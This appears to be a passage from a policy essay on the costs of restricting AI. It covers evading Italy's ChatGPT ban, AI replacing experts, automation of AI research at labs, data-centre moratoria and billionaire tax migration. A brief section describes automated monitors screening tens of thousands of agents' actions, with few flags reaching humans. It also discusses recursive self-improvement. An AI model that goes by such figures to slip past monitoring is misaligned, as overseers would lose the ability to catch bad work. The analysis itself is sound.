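Investors expected the ban to do some harm. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to the technology did about 9 percent worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones, and that the effect was largest for smaller and younger firms. Analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) adds that their forecasts became less accurate and that the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened, a sign that investors were less sure of their value.

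Many people got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a significant increase in the use of tools for bypassing censorship, and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) shows a sudden jump in searches for virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, and in the use of Tor, a network that hides who is browsing. The measured effect therefore understates the effect of losing access, because the average includes people who never lost it. If a third of the programmers had evaded the ban and carried on as usual, the 8.7 percent fall would mean a fall of 13 percent among the rest.

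A national ban on foreign AI would be easier to evade at home than at work, since many organisations forbid the tools people would use to evade it on their own devices. The ban would therefore probably take AI away from hospitals, law firms and ministries, which obey the law and keep records, while freelance programmers kept using it. So the institutions that most need to replace departed experts would have the least access to foreign AI.

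The Italian evidence is a weak guide to the effects of a lasting ban. The programmers were using the AI of early 2023, which helped them much less than today's would, and few people would emigrate over a service that might return in a few weeks. People would lose more under a permanent ban on far more capable AI, so they would have a stronger reason both to evade the ban and to leave the country.

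### What the buyer still has to supply

Proponents of this view concede that a society must know what to ask for. A ministry without toxicologists can get a good answer about a contaminant it already suspects, but may never think to ask about one it doesn't. Software can reduce this problem by offering advice unprompted. In 2024 Penda's clinicians had to press a button to consult the AI and did so in 47 percent of visits, while in the 2025 trial it commented on their notes automatically. Some preparation also helps. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, a randomised trial with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces, found that those who did some online learning before the consultation scored 2.95 on a test of health awareness, against 2.34 for those who did not. The trial did not measure whether they became healthier.

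The usefulness of foreign AI also depends on local conditions. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, used a language model to classify 18,797 work tasks in 124 economies by whether current technology, including but not only AI, could feasibly take over part of the work there. In low-income countries, 43 percent of the classifications changed from feasible under American conditions to not feasible under local ones, compared with only 7 percent in high-income countries. Machinery, digital records and connected systems made automation more feasible, while reliance on local knowledge and trusted relationships made it less so. These are a model's judgements, but they improved predictions of which technologies firms use. They suggest that a rich society that holds back would have most of what it needs to use foreign AI, unlike a poor one.

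AI use is also heaviest where many people already do cognitive work. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that office and knowledge work makes up 61 percent of jobs in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique. It scores each country by how much of its people's work AI could speed up, from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, and finds that a score 0.10 higher goes with about twelve times as much use of Anthropic's Claude per working-age person. If foreign AI were already standing in for missing experts on a large scale, we might expect heavy use where experts are scarce. This evidence isn't decisive, because poverty and poor internet access explain part of the pattern, but so far people seem to use AI mainly to help with cognitive work they were already doing.

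The other condition is having enough money, and the model may be the smallest expense. Penda's clinics each handle roughly 20,000 consultations a year, so at 4 cents per consultation the AI would cost a clinic less than $800 a year. The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty charity, reports that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI are spending $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics, or $50,000 each. Presumably most of that goes on equipment, training and support. Checking the AI's advice would add to the cost. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that paying experts to review one answer per health worker per day would cost Rwanda more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the fee they paid their own reviewers. A rich society could afford all this without donors, unless the experts and companies it lost had been earning most of its foreign currency.

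## How much expert work AI did without experts by late 2026

Foreign AI can replace departed experts only if it can do their work without an expert on hand. The Kenyan and Nigerian clinics were a hard place to test this, because somebody has to examine the patient and the models were a year or two old. AI companies are about the easiest place, because their staff get the newest models first, know how to use them and do nearly all their work on computers. If these companies still need experts, most other employers presumably do too. But the companies have a commercial reason to make their AI look capable, so their figures need checking against outside evidence.

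### What the laboratories measured

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and collaborated or led in more than 90 percent. It did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

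So on this scale, the share of the work that Claude did without experts is zero, not 26 percent. Anthropic also acknowledged that its own models made the ratings, and a model may be bad at judging how much help a task needed. The rise since February is more informative than the level, as long as the models' rating errors stayed about the same.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives a rough estimate of how much such a share speeds up the whole job. If Claude's 26 percent no longer took any human time and everything else took as long as before, the job would take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

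OpenAI set itself a different target, an "automated research intern", meaning a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research jobs, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had one. By mid-August its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this counts the work handed to agents, not the researchers they could replace. The count can include whole workdays that agents spent on dead ends.

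The share of tasks that needed human help is a better measure. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI does not separate one-line corrections from interventions that rescued the task. It also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not establish, which probably makes the agents look better than they were, because open-ended research has the least certain outcomes.

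OpenAI observed, less formally, that attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours where its teams helped researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that took up the questions. This is a small example of AI replacing advice from more experienced colleagues, one of the spillovers a society loses when its experts leave. But the advice was about troubleshooting, where people soon find out whether it worked.

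### What was left for people

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which includes deciding what to try. By mid-2026 AI was doing most of the engineering. Claude was writing 80 percent of Anthropic's code, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports, and human review had become the bottleneck.

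This is the shortage of checkers that Catalini and colleagues predicted, but Anthropic has responded by automating much of the checking. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any time in August. An automated monitor screens every action before an agent takes it, and the monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of those reach a person. Either AI can already do most of this checking or a good deal of bad work gets through, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

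Choosing what to work on seems to have changed least. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of it. That is weak evidence, because a decision takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. Anthropic tried to test judgement directly by comparing the next step a researcher took with the one Claude proposed. Its Mythos Preview model proposed the better step 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. But the comparison used 129 occasions when the researcher had taken a detour, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Doing better than a person who had chosen badly doesn't establish better judgement overall, though the improvement between models is harder to dismiss.

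### Two research questions given to agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could manage a whole research project. They took the main questions from two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and can be controlled. The other was how to detect when a model's input no longer resembles its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credit for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6.

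One paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The engineering had gone well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

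The agents' problems began when those hypotheses failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small experiments. With more than 100 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that nobody could build such a detector, a claim its evidence came nowhere near supporting. AI reviewers told the agents about many of the flaws the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

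Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and got much the same result, except that this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The evidence is still thin. It covers two questions, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also could not report failure instead of writing a paper. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team could not properly test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research, and newer models have come out since.

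A more basic objection is that AI may not need open-ended research to improve. Much progress could come from raising measurable scores, which agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended questions.

If the result holds more widely, it matters which experts a society loses. A society could hand much of its departing engineers' work to agents. But if it lost the senior researchers who can tell when a line of work has failed, it would run plenty of competent experiments on badly chosen questions, with perhaps nobody to notice. The AI reviewers offer some hope of catching such mistakes, since they found the main flaws. But they might have criticised everything, and Kirgis and colleagues could not find out with only two bad papers to judge.

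### Whether AI's progress feeds itself

How long this judgement stays with people depends partly on whether AI speeds up its own improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of training compute. In their calibration this requires

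*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They set it at 1, because efficiency and effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's capabilities index. *c* is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, and they estimate it at 6.5. So *e* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point.

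They estimate the actual figure at 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain.

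Neither number is reliable. The fourfold gain comes from a staff survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR, a research organisation that measures AI's abilities, also warns in its review of an Anthropic risk report (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*) that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling would come to only about 4 percent per point.

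The threshold could be wrong too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, based on a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining, the first stage of training a model. They also list two estimates for all stages together, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below their estimate of 9 percent. They also expect *e* to keep rising. So the calculation gives some reason to think that the loop was not sustaining itself by September 2026, but not much reason to think that it won't be by 2028.

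Progress could also accelerate in only a narrow set of skills. AI research may mostly need skills whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while medicine and regulation depend on messier data and slower feedback. Experts would then lose their importance at different times in different fields. A society might be able to lose its programmers with little harm years before it could safely lose its toxicologists.

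### Science at the computer and at the bench

Outside AI research, the newest models are improving quickly at scientific work done on a computer. R&D World reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 52.6 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test in which an AI agent carries out research tasks. The model it replaced scored 24.7 percent. The new model still failed nearly half the test, so a scientist who delegated this work would need to check which results were wrong.

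Work with physical materials is further behind, or at least the evidence is older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial run in a laboratory between June and August 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use language models and the other could use only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the other group.

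The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, though chance alone could plausibly explain it. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion.

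The trial used mid-2025 models, and no published trial seems to have repeated it with 2026 models, which might give better instructions or correct a mistake from a photograph. Still, the trial suggests that AI advice did not turn beginners into virologists over a summer. This is partly good news for a society that gives up dangerous virology, because outsiders would also struggle to do the banned work. But the society would struggle to have newcomers with AI take over the vaccine and diagnostic work of the virologists who left.

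### What companies paid for researchers

Pay is a useful check on these measures, because a company loses money if it overpays people it could replace. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered his staff $100 million signing bonuses. That summer the New York Times reported that a 24-year-old researcher had accepted about $250 million over four years from Meta after turning down half as much. Meta's executives replied that only a few senior hires received such sums.

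This fits the view that experts matter more while some essential task still needs them, but Restrepo's model can also explain it. In his equation, *Y* = *A*(*Q* + *E*), most experts add to *E*, but someone who finds a better algorithm raises *A*, the output of every unit of compute. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing (an invented figure) and one researcher makes it 1 percent more productive, she is worth about $100 million a year to the company. Her value grows with the company's compute until the compute can find the algorithm without her. Cowen's exception for AI researchers is much the same. So both views predict very high pay before AI research is automated, and they differ only on how widely it spreads and how long it lasts.

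It is harder to tell whether researchers' pay rose or fell in 2026. Companies do not publish individual offers, and much of the pay is in shares, whose value rises with the company's whether or not the researcher has become harder to replace. Spending on agents is easier to track. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to about $150,000 a year, which is comparable to a professional's salary. The figure for the heaviest users comes to about $1.75 million, still far below the largest reported pay offer, which works out at over $60 million a year.

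Hiring had not slowed by 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at frontier laboratories doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year over a longer period, so companies seem to be adding both people and computing, with computing growing somewhat faster.

AI has also been taking on more valuable work. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated each task's value by comparing it with freelance job advertisements. The typical value rose by about 25 percent over that period. If AI is replacing the people who used to do such tasks, freelance rates for that work should eventually fall.

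| View | What it predicts for pay | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An expert becomes worth only the computing that replaces her | Premiums stop growing and fall towards the cost of replacement, in engineering before research | Pay that keeps rising for years in work AI does unaided |
| Experts matter more until the last essential task is automated | Pay rises for people who do what AI can't, and falls for those whose skills it replaces | Falling pay for research judgement while AI still lacks it |
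| The penalty moves to computing, capital, sites and model access | Salaries shrink as a share of research spending, even if some individuals earn more | Salary bills that grow faster than spending on computing |
| Foreign AI can stand in for the experts who left | Pay for ordinary expertise falls even in countries that build no AI | High pay for that work where foreign AI is cheap and legal |

Pay can be misleading in the short run. Companies may overpay in a race for market share, or underpay people whose visas tie them to one employer. Professional licences can also keep wages high even after AI can do the work, so if a society bars AI from radiology, its radiologists' salaries won't show whether it can do their job.

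### Evidence that could settle the dispute

AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they track several measures, including capital's share of spending on AI research. If that share rose towards 100 percent while research kept its pace, people would be dropping out of the work, as Restrepo expects. If it levelled off, the work still done by people would be limiting how fast research could go. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how they divide research spending between people and computing, and would like a randomised trial of how much more researchers get done with a more capable model. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'.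 They could check whether tasks that Claude "leads" needed as little help as its ratings imply.

The most direct test would remove the expert. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models and more papers. If the original authors began to accept the agents' work, research judgement would no longer be a strong candidate for the last task that needs humans. A fuller test would give the same project to experts with AI, to beginners with AI and to AI alone. If all three did equally well, even on questions that nobody had prepared for them, a society could lose its experts in that field with little harm to its research. But the results from clinical officers in Kenya and novices in Hong's laboratory give some reason to expect that beginners with AI would do much worse than experts with AI. In that case, a society that had lost its experts would get less out of the same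 model than the countries they had moved to.

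## Whether data centers and wealth leave places that restrict them

If the risk of restrictive policies shifts from losing talent to losing computing and capital, data centres and money should leave faster than experts do. Enough governments have now restricted data centres to test part of this prediction. In November 2026, California also voted on a tax that some of its billionaires had apparently moved away to avoid.

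These governments were worried about electricity, water, land and hospital budgets. None was trying to limit AI, and their residents could still use any AI model they liked. The cases are good evidence about how easily data centers and wealthy owners move, but only indirect evidence about what a society would lose by restraining AI.

### Singapore's halt and the growth of Johor

In 2019 Singapore stopped allowing new data centres, though existing ones stayed open. According to *Interim Report* (Chow, Lai and Liu, 2023), the government did this because of energy use and carbon emissions. Data centres took about 7 percent of the country's energy supply. Singapore is short of land and too warm for operators to cool servers with outside air, as they do in temperate countries during winter. By 2021 it had 93 data centres with more than 1,000 megawatts (MW) of capacity, making it the leading hub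 in Asia Pacific.

w.media's *Johor* (2024), a trade magazine article, traces the data centre boom in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the border, to Singapore's halt. According to DC Byte, a firm that tracks the industry, Johor's capacity grew from 10 MW at the start of 2021 to more than 1,500 MW by 2024, though the later figure includes buildings under construction, committed capacity and projects in early planning. BusinessToday's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026) reports an August 2026 analysis by the rating agency Fitch, which cites figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. In the first half of 2026, Johor had 1,110 MW in operation, 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned. The growth was real, but two years later Johor was still operating only about three quarters of the capacity often quoted for 2024.

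The halt alone cannot explain growth on this scale. More than a year into it, Johor still had only 10 MW. Construction of one of the first big campuses there began in April 2022, the year Singapore lifted the halt. In 2023 Malaysia introduced a fast track for power approvals, which cut the wait for a new data centre from three or four years to as little as 12 months. Demand for AI computing then rose sharply worldwide. Land, energy and labour were also cheaper in Johor than in Singapore, and would have been without the halt.

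Singapore's selective reopening probably mattered at least as much. Since 2022 a new data centre there may draw at most 1.3 units of electricity for every unit that reaches its computers. It also needs the highest green-building certificate and a credible plan to run entirely on renewable energy. The government still rations capacity, and its latest provisional award of 200 MW was well short of what applicants requested. Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor.

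Chow and colleagues interviewed 31 people in the industry about what stayed and what left. The interviewees complained that the halt squeezed supply and raised costs for operators and their customers. They expected work that uses sensitive data or needs an instant response, such as financial trading and AI, to stay in Singapore at a higher price. Storage, video streaming, social media and cryptocurrency mining could move to cheaper places. They remained confident in Singapore's position because of its 25 undersea cables, reliable grid and trusted legal system. Their confidence is more persuasive than their complaints, because people in an industry have a reason to exaggerate the harm that limits do to it.

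Singapore therefore lost construction work, and the rent and tax on buildings that went elsewhere. The consultancy AlphaBeta estimated that data centres directly employed 7,000 people and their suppliers another 17,000, while fast cloud services supported 1.2 million jobs. Most of the jobs supported by cloud services don't require the data centres to be in Singapore, and Johor is close enough to provide much of the service. Singaporean companies also shared in Johor's growth. Keppel, which Chow and colleagues describe as owned by the state investor Temasek, built Johor's first data centre in 2020. As in the IMF model, some income from machines abroad goes to owners at home.

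Without the halt, Singapore would probably have built more data centers, but nowhere near as many as Johor. If about 1,000 MW took 7 percent of Singapore's energy supply, adding Johor's working capacity would have taken nearly another 8 percent. Adding everything Johor has working, under construction or planned would have taken about 29 percent. Singapore is a crowded island with climate commitments and was unlikely to allow that, so it would have done some rationing anyway. It lost about three years of data center growth to the halt itself, mostly before the AI boom.

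The arrangement also leaves Singapore dependent on Malaysia's willingness to host data centers. Malaysia has tightened its own rules on power efficiency, water and renewable energy, which Fitch thinks may slow construction. Chow and colleagues' interviewees worried about corruption and unfamiliar courts in the region, and some proposed a zone near Singapore with special legal status where companies could keep sensitive data.

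### New York and Texas

On 14 July 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide pause on large data centres in the United States. For up to a year the state will issue no environmental permits to data centres that can draw at least 50 MW, enough for about 45,000 homes.

*New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) quotes two lawyers who expected New York to lose deals to other states, but neither named a project that had moved. The moratorium was nine days old at the time, and lawyers who advise developers are not neutral. New York had only nine large data centres in operation, with 205 MW, compared with 7,036 MW in Texas and 17,378 MW in Virginia, according to the research company Cleanview. The data centres at risk are the 25 more it had planned, with 9,797 MW between them. One of the lawyers thought that some developers would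 stay and build just under the limit, at 49 MW.

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, supports Governor Hochul's data center pause, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). The group prefers the pause to a stricter bill that the legislature passed in June. The bill would stop projects of 20 MW or more and make data centers produce their own power, and Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto it. The group's support suggests that its members can wait a year, though they may just have feared the bill more.

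New York plans to charge for access afterwards. Governor Hochul suggests that developers pay host communities $1 million per megawatt. In June the town of East Fishkill banned data centres for three years, which blocked a possible 1,000 MW project (WAMC, *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan, says not a 'single tax*, 2026). At Hochul's rate, the developer would have owed the town $1 billion. If developers pay such sums, that will be good evidence that sites are scarcer than the theory of mobile capital assumes.

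The Texas pause covered far more proposed capacity. In August Governor Greg Abbott stopped approvals of new grid connections for data centres while officials audited them, and in September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits too. Requests to join the grid came to 474 gigawatts, compared with record demand of a little over 90 gigawatts (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The chair of the state's utility commission had already said in June that much of this load would never materialise (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*). A developer can file several requests for one project, and a 2025 law makes applicants disclose the duplicates.

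The permit freeze lasted eight weeks, a short delay for the projects that had been waiting. The agency resumed its reviews on 16 November, before the grid operator had published its findings, and the first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. Building had continued in the meantime. By 10 September Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at a large AI campus in Abilene. The agency also kept clearing some construction permits until environmental groups noticed, and it then suspended them and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised her own pause until legislators pass new laws.

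### Local bans and the lawsuits against them

More than 300 American cities, towns and counties have banned or paused data centres, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). Some of these limits have been withdrawn or declared invalid. Hill County, Texas, paused new data centres for up to a year, and a developer sued it for $100 million, arguing that it had no power to do so. Two weeks after imposing the pause, the county replaced it with a checklist for developers. Logan County, Illinois, approved a 12-month pause in May 2026, but the local state's attorney declared it invalid. *Data center moratorium declared invalid* (Olsen, 2026) reports that a $5 billion project there could come to a vote as early as August.

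Hill County's chief official, County Judge Shane Brassell, gave a rare first-hand account of projects leaving. He said that the county's pause did not stop every project but that some of the "less desirable" ones "left the county". FlaglerLive's *Texas County Rescinds Its Data Center Moratorium After $100 Million Lawsuit* reports his remark but not where those projects went. It also reports that almost half of the data centres planned in Texas would be outside any city, compared with 12 percent of existing ones. Texas cities can use zoning to refuse a data centre, but counties usually cannot. Developers may be choosing places that cannot refuse them, though cheap land would also draw them there.

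Companies sometimes gave up even where the law seemed to favour them. Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, and planned four data centres there. After residents objected, it agreed in October never to build them and gave the county 25 acres and $5 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), a repost that relies on the Washington Post. Loudoun could turn down the project more easily than a county with no data centres, which would have given up its first tax revenue from them. Loudoun's roughly 233 existing data-centre buildings paid about $1.2 billion in property tax in fiscal 2026, or 39 percent of the county's budget, and they cannot leave because of a decision about one campus.

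### Cancelled, delayed or moved

Three organisations have tried to count the projects that local opposition stopped. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts blocked and delayed projects together. Heatmap Pro counts only cancellations after sustained opposition (figures summarised in Random Lengths News, *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). The company Relae also counts cancellations (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026).

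| Count | Period in 2026 | What it includes | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, from Tom's Hardware | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro, from Random Lengths News | January–September | Cancelled | – | at least $260 billion |
| Heatmap Pro, from Random Lengths News | July–September | Cancelled | – | about $130 billion |
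| Relae, from McLaren | July–September | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

For the same three months, Heatmap Pro's total is twice Relae's. Heatmap considers its figure an undercount because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned spending. News reports also confuse stopped projects with delayed ones. Jefferson Public Radio, for example, described Data Center Watch's 75 projects as construction that towns "stopped", although some of it was only delayed.

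Of the 16 cancellations Relae counted, seven were projects that local governments formally refused, four were projects they blocked with zoning bans, and five were projects that developers withdrew. The same quarter a year earlier had seven cancellations in all. Heatmap Pro's data suggest that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled, so opposition is a serious obstacle to building on a particular site.

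None of these counts tracks where the investment goes after a cancellation. The developer may build the same capacity in another county, or nobody may build it, leaving the world with less computing. Which happens depends on whether chips or sites with power are scarcer. Suppose (the figures are invented) that chipmakers can supply enough chips this year for 20 gigawatts of data centres, and that there are sites with power for 25. If communities block 3 gigawatts of sites, companies can still install every chip. If instead there are chips for 25 gigawatts but sites for only 20, blocking 3 cuts the total to 17.

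Evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Data centres leased a record 18 gigawatts worldwide in the third quarter, according to figures from the consultancy DatacenterHawk in TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026). North America accounted for 13.5 gigawatts, also a record, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). Half of the year's cancellations, by Heatmap Pro's count, came in the same quarter, and New York and Texas both imposed pauses. Three of the four busiest markets in the world were in Texas. A lease may cover a building that already had its permits, so the pauses did not affect some of this capacity, but local opposition had clearly not stopped the boom.

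DatacenterHawk also found that the share of the world's capacity standing empty fell from 3.5 to 1.8 percent in a year, which suggests that working sites were in short supply. A Goldman Sachs forecast also points to a shortage. Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* reports that the bank expects only about 60 percent of the American capacity planned for next year to open on time, and about half of that planned for two years ahead. Opposition is only one cause of delay, along with shortages of power and equipment. But when sites are this scarce, blocking one probably does reduce total capacity for a year or two, until someone prepares another.

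The busiest market of the quarter was Portsmouth, New Hampshire, which is in the Northeast, like New York. InfoCom gives no reason for Portsmouth's lead. Hochul's order in New York may not be the cause, since companies probably need longer than the eleven weeks after it to negotiate leases of that size. Europe shows a similar pattern without a clear cause. The Nordic countries' share of the market rose from under 10 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, while the share held by Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin fell to 23 percent. TechRadar suggests that the Nordic climate may help.

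Displacement also depends on other places accepting the projects. In October at least 15 other states were considering a ban or pause. If most of them adopted one, more of the blocked projects would have to go abroad or be cancelled. A few local bans mainly move data centres elsewhere, but a great many could slow the growth of AI, which hardly any of these towns intend.

A restriction that pushes a data centre elsewhere can still succeed, depending on why the place imposed it. East Fishkill wanted to protect its water and electricity prices, and it succeeded no matter where the data centre ends up. A society that limits computing because it considers advanced AI dangerous gains almost nothing if the same computers run in another country.

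Most of these figures come from firms that make money from data centres or from selling information about them. DC Byte's totals include plans that may never be built, DatacenterHawk gets its data directly from operators, and Data Center Watch sells its detailed reports. The figures are reasonable evidence that capacity grew in Johor and Texas, but weak evidence about why it grew, because none of these firms had to show what would have happened without the limits.

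### Whether the rich move when governments tax them

There is better academic evidence on whether owners of capital leave than on whether data centers do. *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (Young, Varner and colleagues, 2016) used 13 years of tax returns to follow Americans who reported incomes of at least $1 million. About 2.4 percent of them moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9 percent of the whole population. Few moved for lower taxes, and those who did mostly went to Florida. People with high incomes tend to have businesses, clients and families that tie them to the place where they succeeded.

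A tax on wealth gets a larger response, though moving is only part of it. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) compared Swiss cantons, which set their own rates. When a canton cut its yearly wealth tax by one percentage point, the wealth its residents reported rose by at least 43 percent within six years. About a quarter of the rise, or roughly 10 percent of the canton's taxable wealth, came from taxpayers moving. Rising house prices explained another fifth, and much of the rest was probably wealth people had previously hidden. One percentage point is a large change, equal to a fifth of the income from an investment earning 5 percent a year. The Swiss can also change cantons without leaving their country or, in many cases, their jobs.

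California's Proposition 40 was a harsher test. It would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the net worth, excluding real estate and some retirement accounts, of anyone with more than $1 billion who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who has a fortune of about $260 billion, moved his residence to Nevada shortly before that date, according to Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won* (2026). The tax would have cost him around $13 billion.

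Supporters expected the tax to raise $100 billion over five years. A Stanford study described by CBS News put the figure at about $30 billion. It found that billionaires who had already left, including Brin, his co-founder Larry Page and the investor Peter Thiel, had taken about $540 billion out of the tax's reach, or 30 percent of the state's billionaire wealth. A 5 percent tax on that wealth would have raised $27 billion, so the departures explain well under half of the $70 billion gap between the two estimates. The rest must come from other differences, such as how much tax the remaining billionaires would have avoided. Brin alone accounts for nearly half of the $540 billion, so a large share of wealth can leave with a few people. Some of those who left may have been planning to go anyway.

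Economists on the other side, including the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, pointed out that California had attracted more venture funding since the proposal appeared. They also calculated that billionaires' state income tax between 2019 and 2025 came to only 1.6 percent of their $1.4 trillion gain in wealth. That is about $22 billion, or roughly $3 billion a year. If those who left had paid in proportion to their wealth, the state would lose about $1 billion a year, and even the Stanford study's $30 billion would cover that for decades. This estimate of the loss leaves out the tax they might have paid later on selling their shares, which could be much larger.

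In November, 52 percent of California voters rejected Proposition 40, a proposed tax on billionaires, according to the Associated Press story *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, published by WFTV. They narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bars the state from imposing new taxes on financial assets unless another ballot measure reverses it. Opponents of the billionaire tax, including Governor Gavin Newsom, had warned that it would drive billionaires and their tax payments out of the state. They also outspent supporters ten to one, so it is hard to know how much the warning persuaded voters. On the same day, Washington voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted an 8.4 percent rate above the same threshold. Voters evidently worried less about losing people with high incomes than about losing billionaires, and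 the research on millionaires suggests they were right.

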